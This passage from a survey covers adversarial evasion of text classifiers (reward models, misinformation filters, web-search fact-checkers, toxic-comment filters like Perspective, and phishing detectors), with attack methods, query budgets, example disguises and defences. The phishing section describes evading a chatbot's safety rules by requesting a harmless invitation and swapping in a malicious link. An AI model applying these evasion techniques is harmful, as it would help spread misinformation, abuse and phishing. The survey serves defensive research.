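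$$\text{penalty} = w \cdot \max\bigl(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\bigr)^2$$

Here $s$ is the model's score and $w$ is the penalty's weight. They used this for random edits, for word swaps guided by gradients (HotFlip) and for inserted sentences, and also tried PGD, the embedding-space method. The table gives their results for rerankers. The middle columns show the average number of edits an attacker needed to rank an irrelevant passage first, with failed attacks counted as 512. The last column shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence raised a relevant passage's score.

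| Trained on | Random edits needed | HotFlip swaps needed | Inserted sentence succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts only | 122 | 62 | 21.1% |
| Random edits | 270 | 106 | 23.0% |
| HotFlip swaps | 202 | 178 | 21.8% |
| Shifted embeddings (PGD) | 168 | 76 | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 0.2% |
| All four | 273 | 151 | 0.3% |

Training on edits gave no useful protection against inserted sentences, and training on inserted text made the rerankers slightly easier to attack with edits. For reward models, however, training on inserted text raised the number of random edits needed for a successful attack from 98 to 163. Training on both protected rerankers against both kinds of attack and slightly improved their search results on ordinary texts. A spammer can edit words and add harmless sentences in the same email, so a spam filter would need training on both.

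After the combined training, random edits still succeeded against 80.8% of the passages, and HotFlip against 94.5%. The training made attacks take longer but did not stop most of them, so it would have looked much more effective with a smaller attack budget. In a separate test on another kind of search model, strong training on random edits appeared to cut their success rate from 72% to 9%, but the rate was 78% when Tamber and colleagues let the attack try up to 16 times as many candidate texts.

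A test of that strength takes a lot of compute. The combined training of a reward model with 3 billion parameters, including its ordinary training, took about nine hours on four H100 graphics processors, or 36 processor-hours. Running the full HotFlip attack on 300 answers took about another 24 processor-hours.

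## Misinformation filters: attackers who can query the system

Someone who wants to get a false story past a social network's filter rarely has a copy of the classifier. They submit a version, see whether it goes through and try another, so the number of attempts limits them more than computing power does. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, simulated such attackers with the BODEGA benchmark, which counts every query. The strongest attack changed the classification of 90% of news articles but needed about 910 queries per article.

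### Four tasks, eight attacks and four classifiers

BODEGA covers four kinds of text. The average lengths below come from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), a later study of the same data.

| Task | Text | Average length | Counts as non-credible if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | A whole news article | 709 words | it comes from a strongly partisan outlet |
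| Propaganda | One sentence from a news article | 24 words | it uses one of 14 propaganda techniques |
| Fact-checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | 41 words | the evidence refutes the claim |
| Rumours | A Twitter post with its replies | 320 words | the post has no reliable source |

The hyperpartisan news classifier learns the style of partisan outlets and does not check facts. The fact-checking classifier compares a claim with evidence, but it has to be given that evidence.

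Przybyła and colleagues trained four classifiers for each task: a small LSTM with 1 million parameters, BERT, and the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's family of open language models. Most make many mistakes even without an attacker. An F-score is high only if a classifier catches most non-credible texts and is usually right when it flags one. BERT's F-score is 0.94 on fact-checking but between 0.64 and 0.75 on the other tasks. A platform that deleted posts based only on such a classifier's output would delete many legitimate ones.

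Seven of the eight attacks use the classifier's scores to guide a search. They include TextFooler, DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to generate replacement words. The eighth, SCPN, paraphrases the whole text without using the scores. The simulated attacker also knows what type of model the filter uses, has its training data and can submit unlimited queries. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that real platforms reveal almost nothing about their filters.

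In the untargeted version of the benchmark, any changed verdict counts as a success, even if the change corrects the classifier's mistake. The targeted version matches what a propagandist wants. It uses only non-credible texts that the classifier had flagged, and an attack succeeds only if it makes the classifier label the text credible.

### How the BODEGA score works

Unlike most attack papers, BODEGA sets no minimum similarity. It multiplies three factors for each text:

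$$\text{BODEGA score} = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic score} \times \text{character score}$$

Confusion is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same, and lies between 0 and 1. The character score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

where the edit distance is the smallest number of single characters that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

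One sentence in the propaganda task begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and describes the Trump administration as firm with Russia. The LSTM correctly labelled it as propaganda with 94.76% certainty. BERT-Attack tried 26 versions of the sentence and selected one that replaces "Despite" with "Given". The LSTM labelled that version as not propaganda, with 54.65% certainty.

Turning "Despite" into "Given" takes six edits, and the original sentence has 131 characters, so the character score is $1 - 6/131 = 0.954$. The average semantic score for this attack against this classifier on propaganda sentences is 0.72. Using that average as the semantic score here, the BODEGA score is $1 \times 0.72 \times 0.954 = 0.69$.

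The new word makes the "hysteria" a reason for the conclusion rather than an obstacle to it. But the loaded language is still there, so the label still fits. A threshold of 0.45 would have caught this version, but the attack stopped as soon as the score fell below 0.5 and could have changed more words.

A benchmark result is the average score over all texts, with failed attacks counted as zero. An average of 0.5 can therefore mean that half the attacks succeeded with barely noticeable changes to the text, or that all of them succeeded but damaged the text considerably.

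### Longer texts take more queries

The table gives BERT-Attack's untargeted results, averaged over the four classifiers.

| Task | Verdicts changed | Queries per text | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 90% | 910 | 0.56 |
| Propaganda | 72% | 76 | 0.46 |
| Fact-checking | 83% | 153 | 0.57 |
| Rumours | 62% | 860 | 0.25 |

Like TextFooler, BERT-Attack ranks the words before replacing any, so a long article takes hundreds of queries before the first replacement. An article also offers more places to make a change, and a few altered words leave its message intact. A genetic algorithm did slightly better on propaganda sentences, with a score of 0.49, but took 887 queries per sentence. SCPN needed only about 12 queries per article and changed 82% of the verdicts, but its semantic score was 0.09, so it preserved little of the original meaning.

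Rumours look like the hardest task for an attacker partly because about two thirds of the threads are not rumours. In the untargeted version, BERT-Attack changed only 52% of the larger Gemma model's verdicts, with 977 queries. In the targeted version, it made the model miss every rumour that the model had originally flagged, with an average of 202 queries.

### Larger classifiers were not reliably safer

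The next table shows the BODEGA score of the best targeted attack on each classifier. A higher score means a more vulnerable classifier.

| Task | LSTM | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

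On fact-checking, the best attack scored 27% higher against Gemma than against the much smaller BERT. It got 80% of the correctly flagged false claims past Gemma and 62% past BERT. On hyperpartisan news, BERT was more vulnerable. The attack got 95% of flagged articles past BERT and 55% past Gemma.

Przybyła and colleagues leave the cause open. One possible cause is the training method. They adjusted all of BERT's parameters, but for Gemma they trained only a small set of added ones, at reduced numerical precision. The two Gemma models share that method, and on fact-checking they differ by only 0.02, which could easily be chance in a test with about 200 false claims.

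The gap of 18 percentage points on fact-checking is too large to be explained by the larger Gemma flagging difficult texts that BERT misses, even if those texts are easier to get past the filter. BERT's F-score is 0.94 and Gemma's is 0.97, so there are too few such texts.

The type of attack made a clearer difference. DeepWordBug's typing errors got 27% of flagged false claims past BERT but only 3% past the larger Gemma model, which also resisted typing errors better on the other three tasks. Size, or the broader pretraining that comes with it, seems to help against misspellings more than against well-chosen words. Attackers can choose whichever attack works best, so a classifier's robustness depends on how well it resists the strongest one. Howe and colleagues likewise found that size alone did not reliably protect spam classifiers.

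### A contest in which the winners changed the facts

In 2024, six teams tried to improve on these attacks in a contest at CheckThat!, an evaluation campaign for misinformation research. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The organizers added a fifth task, which covered COVID-19 misinformation on Twitter. They also added a RoBERTa classifier that they had trained on texts altered by BERT-Attack, and the teams first saw it a week before the deadline. Teams could send unlimited queries, and one averaged 15,458 per rumour thread.

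Adversarial training helped against BERT-Attack, the attack used in training, but only on some tasks. On propaganda, BERT-Attack changed 32% of the adversarially trained classifier's verdicts, compared with 70% of an ordinary BERT classifier's. On fact-checking, it changed 79% and 77%, respectively. Part of the difference may come from using RoBERTa instead of BERT. The winning team, OpenFact, still changed 93% of the adversarially trained classifier's verdicts on propaganda and at least 99% on news, fact-checking and COVID-19.

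The organizers then took 100 successful attacks per team on the trained fact-checking classifier and asked two people per attack whether the altered text had kept its meaning. The last column below multiplies the share of changed verdicts by the share of texts that kept their meaning.

| Team | Main method | BODEGA score | Verdicts changed | Meaning kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | Replaces or removes words | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
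| OpenFact | Replaces words | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters, split words | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Replaces words | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters, some new words | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The human judgements almost reverse the automatic ranking. In fact-checking, the swapped word is often the fact being checked. One of BERT-Attack's texts in the original benchmark changes "1986 film" to "1987 film", which makes a true claim false, so the classifier is right to change its verdict. In this part of the contest, TextTrojaners' altered texts had an average BLEURT semantic score of 0.84, but people found that only 7% of the sampled texts had kept their meaning.

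The attacks that did keep the meaning relied mostly on look-alike characters, which a platform can convert back to ordinary letters before classification. Fact-checking classifiers are therefore more robust than the automatic scores suggest. This doesn't apply to hyperpartisan news, where changing a few words in a 700-word article seldom changes its meaning.

### Limiting what attackers learn from queries

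Przybyła, Wu and colleagues consider limited access to the classifier the first barrier against such attacks. A platform can hide the classifier's scores, which attacks like TextFooler need to compare synonyms. It can also delay its verdicts, so that each attempt takes hours instead of seconds. But if it publishes posts during the delay, people will read the false ones.

Limits on posting have a more predictable effect. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion cite estimates that social networks let one user submit 10 to 100 posts a day. At 50 a day, the 910 queries for a news article would take 18 days, and by then the story may be old. An attacker with 20 accounts could finish in a day, so the platform also has to recognize near-identical submissions from different accounts and ban accounts that keep sending them.

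These measures make it harder for honest users to correct a post or appeal its removal, because the post disappears late and without explanation. Przybyła and colleagues also note that regulation such as the EU's Digital Services Act may push platforms to disclose more about how they moderate.

An attacker can respond by training a substitute classifier for the same task, testing changes on it, and submitting only the finished text. Many classifiers start from the same few pretrained models, so Przybyła and colleagues expect them to share weaknesses. Na, Choi and Lee (2025) tested this approach in *Q-FAKER* on spam, toxic posts and other harmful texts. Most of the standard search attacks almost never succeeded when limited to ten queries. An attack built on a substitute needed no queries to the target, and its success rate ranged from almost zero on one spam collection to about half on texts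 containing sensitive information. This attack keeps the first half of a text and writes a new second half, so the original message may be lost.

Attackers who repeatedly target the same filter can also learn which changes tend to work, so they need fewer queries for the next text. Frequent updates to the classifier make this knowledge outdated. *RADAR* (2026) describes deployment as "a moving target" for this reason. It trains a fake-news detector against a model that keeps rewriting its articles in response to the detector's verdicts.

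### Language models that need only 50 attempts

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion designed the TREPAT attack to work within a limit of 50 queries. It splits a text into sentences or phrases and has a language model rephrase each one, usually in a less formal style. It then breaks each rephrasing into separate changes, such as "rise of" to "surge in", and uses beam search to look for a combination that alters the classifier's verdict. A simpler variant submits the complete rephrasings. Most of the processing runs on the attacker's computer, so fewer queries go to wordings that make no sense.

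The table shows the share of BERT's verdicts that each attack changed. The first column gives results from the original benchmark, with no limit on queries.

| Task | BERT-Attack, no limit | BERT-Attack, 50 queries | TREPAT, complete rephrasings | TREPAT, separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 96% | 0% | 30% | 19% |
| Propaganda | 70% | 35% | 56% | 39% |
| Fact-checking | 77% | 31% | 64% | 44% |
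| Rumours | 44% | 5% | 17% | 14% |

With a limit of 50 queries, BERT-Attack never succeeds on news articles, because it uses up its queries before it has finished ranking the words. TREPAT still succeeds in 30% of its attacks under the same limit. That may be enough for a propagandist who has many articles to place and doesn't need any particular one to get through. TREPAT outperformed the older attacks at limits from 10 to 100 queries, but at 250 a thorough search over single words did better.

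The complete rephrasings do more damage to the meaning of short texts, with an average semantic score of 0.54 on propaganda sentences, compared with 0.71 for the separate changes. Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best older attack for each task and classifier. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's version as closer in meaning 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. The comparison doesn't show how many of TREPAT's texts were good enough to use.

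TREPAT still needs the classifier's scores. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion kept this requirement so that a platform could use the method to test its own filter, but outsiders could not easily use it against a deployed one. A platform that shows only its decisions should therefore be harder to attack than the table suggests. But the language model in these tests had only 7 billion parameters, and it often replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms that didn't fit the text. A more capable or less cautious model would probably do better.

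An attacker may not need to query the detector at all, because a single neutral rewrite could help a fake article pass. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had a language model rewrite whole articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing the facts. Detectors tended to call neutral articles real and emotional ones fake.

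The AdSent defence uses a language model to rewrite every incoming article in a neutral tone, then classifies the result with a detector trained on neutral articles. This removes the tone that the attacker was manipulating. However, the platform has to run a language model over every article it checks, and any fact that the rewriting loses or alters never reaches the detector. An attacker who knew about AdSent could leave the tone alone and change something that neutral rewriting preserves, such as the order of the claims.

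### Fact-checkers that search the web

Attackers can evade a filter that judges style by rewriting the same false claim in a different style. A system that looks up each claim should be harder to fool, and several recent fact-checkers use a language model to search the web and weigh the evidence. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attacked three of these fact-checkers by rewording the claims.

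The attack never queries the target while looking for a rewrite that works. A language model rewrites a claim, a substitute fact-checker with web search judges it, and other components check whether the meaning has changed and choose what to try next. The rewrites name people and places indirectly, add true but irrelevant background, or make the sentence more complicated. These changes can make the fact-checker search for the wrong things or miss the main claim. The test used 1,642 claims, about half of them true.

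| Fact-checker | Accuracy, original claims | Under the best older attack | Under DECEIVE-AFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 69.1% | 61.9% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 55.2% | 51.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 70.6% | 53.7% |

The new attack cut DEFAME's accuracy by 25 percentage points, to little better than guessing. A query limit would have made no difference, because the attacker sent DEFAME only finished claims. The older attacks altered characters or spelling. Against LEMMA, which was the least accurate to begin with, the new attack did only four percentage points more damage than crude misspellings.

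Some of these successes are open to doubt. For the final count, Ou and colleagues relaxed their automatic test of meaning so that the two versions of a claim only had to avoid contradicting each other, rather than each imply the other. They had people check the cases that failed the stricter test. One of their strategies adds conditional or speculative wording. "The minister may have taken a bribe" doesn't contradict "The minister took a bribe", but it is much easier to defend as true. The results also include true claims that the fact-checker wrongly rejected, which is a different harm from letting a false claim through.

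Ou and colleagues propose training fact-checkers on pairs of original and reworded claims, and checking the search queries and the evidence before the system reaches a verdict. Checking the evidence would also matter because attackers can plant false documents where a fact-checker will find them, or surround a false post with invented comments. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) review both kinds of attack in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*. They want researchers to measure the risk from attackers with a stated budget instead of reporting accuracy on a fixed test set. For fact-checkers, that budget would have to cover planted evidence as well as queries.

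## Toxic-comment filters: evasion that changes over time

People who post insults seldom test dozens of versions of a message, though a propagandist may do so with an article. They write "id10t" or "stuuupid", which readers understand and other users copy. The adversary is a crowd of ordinary users, most without technical skill, who can pick up a new disguise once filters catch the old one. Their main constraint is that other people must still be able to read the message.

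### How Perspective's first weaknesses aged

The best-documented filter of this kind is Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including The New York Times built it into their comment systems.

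Simple misspellings defeated the first version of Google's Perspective API. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) changed "idiot" to "idiiot" in one comment, and its toxicity score fell from 0.84 to 0.20. A dot inside "moron" lowered another comment's score from 0.80 to 0.13. An altered spelling that worked in one sentence was likely to work in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of them. The filter also raised false alarms because it reacted to insulting words even when they were negated. The first comment still scored 0.73 when it was changed to say "you're not an idiot".

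These attacks later stopped working. In 2022, Ye, Le and Lee submitted the same two disguised comments and got toxicity scores of 0.88 and 0.86 (*NoisyHate*, 2023). A published attack on a live filter, or a published measurement of the filter's robustness, can therefore be out of date within a few years.

### Disguises from people and from programs

Many attack programs make spelling changes that people rarely use. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) had several programs generate every disguise they could for more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched for those disguises in 34 million comments on news sites. Only 7.1% of the disguises from TextBugger, an attack designed to imitate human typing errors, appeared there, and only 0.27% of those from DeepWordBug did.

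Le and colleagues instead collected over 600,000 real disguised spellings from 18 million sentences. Their program, ANTHRO, gives each word a code for how it sounds, treating look-alike characters as the letters they replace, so "Democrats" and "demokRATs" get the same code. To find disguises of a word, ANTHRO looks up all spellings with the same code and keeps those within a set number of single-character edits of the word. 55.7% of its disguises for the same offensive words appeared in the news comments.

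Disguises written by people were also harder to undo. When Le and colleagues converted accents and look-alike characters back to ordinary letters and then ran a spelling corrector, DeepWordBug's success rate against BERT and RoBERTa classifiers fell from about half to 4% or less, but ANTHRO's human-written disguises still succeeded 73.7% of the time. Spelling correctors rely on lists of common errors and small edit distances, and a user can evade both by repeating a letter a few more times.

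That 73.7% comes from a program that queries the classifier to find the most damaging disguise, which a crowd of commenters doesn't do. A test on Perspective separates the two situations. It caught 95% of 200 toxic comments before any changes, 90% when a quarter of the words carried a randomly chosen human disguise, and 82% when half did. When a program searched for the best disguises from ANTHRO and TextBugger combined, Perspective caught 12%. (Le and colleagues call these figures precision, but in a sample of only toxic comments they are presumably the share caught.)

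The NoisyHate benchmark consists of disguised toxic comments that crowd workers thought a person might have written. Ye and colleagues used a BERT classifier to find the most important word in each toxic comment and replaced it with a disguise from ANTHRO. After crowd workers compared the 2,120 results with the originals, 1,339 remained. Workers were most likely to accept capitals that spell a second word, as in "repubLIEcans", and rejected more than 30% of the disguises that dropped letters or used special characters.

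At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of NoisyHate's original sentences and 67.2% of the disguised ones. A RoBERTa classifier caught 91.5% of the originals, the most of any model tested, but no model except Perspective caught more than 55.7% of the disguised sentences, which was BERT's score. Accuracy on ordinary text was again a poor predictor of robustness. Every sentence in NoisyHate is toxic, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms.

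### Learning nine disguises in turn

If disguises keep changing, an operator has to keep updating the filter. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *ContiGuard* with nine kinds of disguise that reached the detector one after another. For each kind, they prepared 2,584 comments for training and 1,294 for testing. They disguised harmless comments in the same way as toxic ones, so a detector could not succeed by flagging anything that looked odd. The table gives the share of comments each detector classified correctly; guessing would get about half right.

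| Disguise | Example | Perspective | OpenAI Moderation | Detoxify (open, multilingual) | ContiGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert symbols | i#dio!t | 77.2% | 66.2% | 60.2% | 85.6% |
| Repeat letters | iiiddiott | 64.6% | 52.2% | 58.5% | 87.2% |
| Swap letters | idito | 70.5% | 61.1% | 56.4% | 85.2% |
| Remove letters | idot | 60.5% | 56.5% | 57.0% | 84.0% |
| Look-alikes | id10t | 64.8% | 50.8% | 82.5% | 90.4% |
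| Mask letters | id\*\*t | 63.3% | 59.4% | 59.2% | 82.9% |
| Abbreviate | BTM ("bite me") | 50.9% | 51.0% | 52.6% | 80.6% |
| Claim authority | "I am a scientist" added | 66.4% | 84.5% | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| Distract | Unrelated words added | 64.4% | 81.1% | 81.9% | 90.2% |
| Average | | 64.7% | 62.5% | 63.9% | 86.5% |

Perspective classified about 87% of the undisguised comments correctly, and OpenAI's service about 84%. The comparison favours ContiGuard because it had trained on all nine disguises. Kang and colleagues also kept only disguised comments that had fooled a detector, and used Perspective's scores to help choose which words to disguise.

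A detector trained on one disguise did well on that disguise but often did no better than guessing on others. Training it on each new disguise in turn causes forgetting, because every update changes the same parameters to reduce errors on the new examples, and those examples don't penalize changes that make it worse at recognizing older disguises. In one case, the detector recognized a comment with look-alike characters when that disguise was new, but missed it after later training on inserted symbols.

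ContiGuard counters this by storing a few representative examples of each old disguise and mixing them into later training. It penalizes the new version of the detector when its internal representations of the stored examples drift from the old version's. Training also discourages the detector from relying on features that push the "toxic" and "harmless" scores in the same direction.

The remaining component is a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which writes down what a disguised comment might mean and any signs that it is toxic. The detector, a BERT model, turns the comment and this explanation into two lists of numbers, $x_p$ and $x_a$, and combines them:

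$$f = \frac{x_p + w\,x_a}{1 + w}$$

The detector calculates the weight $w$ from the differences between the two lists. If $w$ is 0.5, the explanation contributes a third of the result. Explanations help reduce forgetting because the detector processes "id10t" and "i#dio!t" as different strings, but the language model can describe both as "idiot".

The next table shows average accuracy after all nine disguises had arrived, across four different orders of arrival.

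| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each disguise in turn, no protection | 78.3% |
| GEM, the best earlier method for continual training | 81.0% |
| All disguises together | 85.9% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% |
| ContiGuard without the language model's explanations | 82.0% |
| ContiGuard without stored examples | 84.7% |
| ContiGuard without the penalty for drift | 84.9% |

The explanations contributed more than either protection against forgetting. Without the explanations, ContiGuard was only one point ahead of GEM and about four points behind a detector trained on everything at once. An operator that can store a few thousand examples of each disguise could therefore avoid most of the forgetting by retraining on all of them. Continual methods are more useful when privacy rules force the operator to delete old comments, or when the model is too large to retrain often.

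Kang and colleagues also tested ContiGuard on NoisyHate without training it on that dataset. It caught more of the sentences than Perspective (67.2%) or GPT-4o-mini used directly as a detector (80.06%). A version that doesn't call the language model at test time also beat both. NoisyHate contains no harmless sentences, so some of the improvement could come from flagging more comments of every kind.

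The cheaper version processes about 220 comments per second. At Perspective's peak of 500 million requests a day, or about 5,800 per second, it would need roughly 27 detectors running in parallel. The full version would also need 500 million language model calls a day. These would cost $50,000 a day at an assumed hundredth of a cent per call, and each comment would have to wait for its explanation. An operator could spend less by requesting explanations only when the small detector is uncertain.

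The simulation also leaves out the slowest part of the work, which is noticing a new disguise and labelling examples of it before training can begin. ContiGuard instead received thousands of labelled examples each time. The main tests didn't include an adaptive attack either, such as a search for comments that mislead the language model into writing a harmless explanation.

### Switching off one attention head

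Retraining changes a classifier without examining its internal parts. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, looked for the parts that attacks exploit. BERT and RoBERTa each contain 144 attention heads, small components that pass information between the words of a text. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked the classifiers with a white-box method, collected the texts that fooled them, and reran those texts with one head switched off at a time.

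Switching off a single attention head in a RoBERTa classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments raised its accuracy on attacked texts by 70.4 points, to 70.6%, without retraining. The result held on attacked texts that were not used to choose the head. The reported drop in accuracy on clean texts was at most 0.6 points.

That low cost depends on a test set in which only 7.9% of comments were toxic. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, switching off the same head lowered clean accuracy by 11.6 points. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also switched off two heads and varied the share of toxic comments. The cost was 1.67 points when 10% were toxic and 36.88 points when 90% were. If $c_t$ is the cost on toxic comments and $c_h$ the cost on harmless ones, then

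$$0.1\,c_t + 0.9\,c_h = 1.67 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.9\,c_t + 0.1\,c_h = 36.88$$

which gives $c_t \approx 41$ and $c_h \approx -3$. The altered classifier catches about 41 fewer of every 100 ordinary toxic comments and wrongly flags about three fewer of every 100 harmless ones.

The same calculation for attacked texts gives a gain of about 97 points on harmless comments and almost none on toxic ones. The attack counted any wrong label as a success, so many of its texts were harmless comments altered so that the classifier labelled them toxic. Switching off the heads corrects those errors because it makes the classifier label more texts harmless. But people who disguise abuse want it labelled harmless, and switching off the heads gives almost no protection against them while letting more undisguised abuse through.

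Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not test an attacker who knew which heads were switched off. They reused texts made to fool the original classifier, but an adaptive attacker would search for new texts that fool the altered one. The method also worked less well on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. Switching off two heads brought RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked ToxiGen texts to 29.8%, while training on attacked texts brought it to 58.9% without lowering its accuracy on unattacked texts.

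### Unequal results between groups

The benefit of switching off heads varied with the group a comment mentioned. Switching off two heads raised BERT's accuracy on attacked Jigsaw comments by 49.7 points for those about Black people, 57.5 for those about White people and 81.8 for those about Buddhists, although the last figure comes from fewer than 30 examples. On ToxiGen, the gains ranged from 9.8 points for statements about Chinese people to 43.2 for those about Native Americans.

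Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret this as unequal vulnerability, but the figures measure how much accuracy the repair restored, not how easily the attack succeeded. On Jigsaw, the repair helped almost only harmless comments, so a group whose attacked comments were mostly harmless would show a large gain even if the classifier were equally vulnerable for all groups.

The evidence of unequal treatment on ordinary text is stronger. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs, while missing hate directed at marginalized groups. Training a filter to treat unusual spelling as a sign of abuse could increase false alarms for people who write in dialect.

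### Disguises in Korean and Chinese

English benchmarks leave out disguises that depend on another writing system. Korean letters combine into syllable blocks, so a writer can change one consonant or vowel and keep roughly the same sound. Writers can also put Korean words into Latin letters, swap syllables or move the spaces. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, turned these kinds of disguise into rules and combined two to four kinds in each text. A multilingual classifier trained on plain Korean had an F-score of 95.1 on plain text and 53.7 on disguised text. Training on disguised text instead raised these to 96.3 and 89.6. The test texts followed the same rules as the training texts, so the experiment doesn't show how the classifier would handle kinds of disguise absent from its training data.

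People writing in Chinese can disguise toxic words by splitting a character into parts that are characters themselves (精 becomes 米青), substituting characters that sound alike, or writing only the first letter of each syllable in the Latin alphabet. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on eight kinds of disguise. OpenAI's o3-mini caught 91.8% of plain toxic sentences but 48.6% of those with sound-alike characters. GPT-4o caught 72.6% of disguised sentences on average when instructed in Chinese and 44.3% when instructed in English.

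Yang and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on ten examples. It went from catching 50.5% of sentences disguised with initial letters to catching 98.6%, but its false positive rate rose from 2.7% to 30.6%. If 5% of comments were toxic, the share of its flags that were correct would fall from about 50% to about 15%. Native speakers found that the model often misread the disguised words even when it flagged the right sentence, so the training had made it flag more sentences without teaching it what the disguises meant. Putting ten examples of each disguise in the model's instructions worked better, catching 92.5% with a false positive rate of 4.0%. A benchmark with no harmless sentences, such as NoisyHate, would have ranked the trained model higher.

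The problem persists in newer models. *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic missed about half of the toxic texts in the Chinese collection by Yang and colleagues.

### Depending on a filter that someone else controls

Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it offers users no direct help in moving to another service. A publisher that switches to another filter will have to choose new thresholds, because a score of 0.7 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

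Researchers also lose a measurement tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Some used it to measure abuse on social networks, and others used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data or to grade the models' output. When researchers use the same tool to filter the data and grade the output, they can't use the grades to find the filter's mistakes.

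Perspective had been unreliable for such work even while it was running, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public record of changes. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and a ranking of 37 language models changed. Outsiders could measure Perspective's biases but not trace their causes, since Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the training data. The published documentation also didn't mention that the system read only the first 501 characters of each text, so abuse after that point could go undetected.

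Hartmann and colleagues accept that changing slang made retraining necessary. They want a successor to give every version a permanent label, so that operators can use the newest version and researchers can repeat old measurements. They also ask for public model weights and training data, separate results for each language, and funding from several institutions, though they do not estimate the cost. They judge that no available classifier both identifies its versions reliably and states clearly what it measures. OpenAI's free moderation service is an obvious replacement, but the model behind its "latest" label can change.

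A released dataset preserves Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections. Researchers can compare new classifiers with those scores, but after Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to test it on a way of disguising toxic comments that first appears in 2027.

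## Phishing email filters: attackers who rewrite the whole message

A phishing email only has to make its recipient click a link, send money or reply with information. Any wording that achieves this will do, so a phisher can write a new message for every recipient. Someone who disguises an insult has less freedom, because they still want readers to see the insult.

### What has to survive a rewrite

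Attacks like TextFooler start from one text and stay close to it. A phisher, however, can switch from "Your account is locked, confirm your password" to "Hi Dana, the notes from Tuesday's meeting are ready for you to check", with a link to the same fake login page. The two emails share almost no words, and the second doesn't mention a password, so a certificate that covers six changed words in the first doesn't cover the second. Adversarial training has a similar limit. Spam classifiers trained on emails with attack strings added at the end were not reliably protected when the string moved to the start.

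Language models have made this kind of rewriting easy. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry report that 82.6% of phishing emails contain AI-generated text, and an experiment in which fully automated, personalized phishing had a click rate of 54%. A phisher can avoid triggering a chatbot's safety rules by asking for an ordinary invitation and then replacing the link. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that phishing emails written by language models were closer in meaning to legitimate emails than older phishing emails were.

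### Ten detectors on phishing by people and by language models

In a 2026 benchmark, researchers tested ten phishing detectors as released, without further training. Five came from academic research. The researchers classed the other five as industrial. These included Rspamd and SpamAssassin, free filters that many mail servers use, but no large email provider's filter. The messages came from recent public datasets. The researchers sorted the machine-written ones by how someone had prompted the model, such as by making a plain request, giving it a role, or asking it to rewrite an existing message.

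The main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four possible outcomes:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

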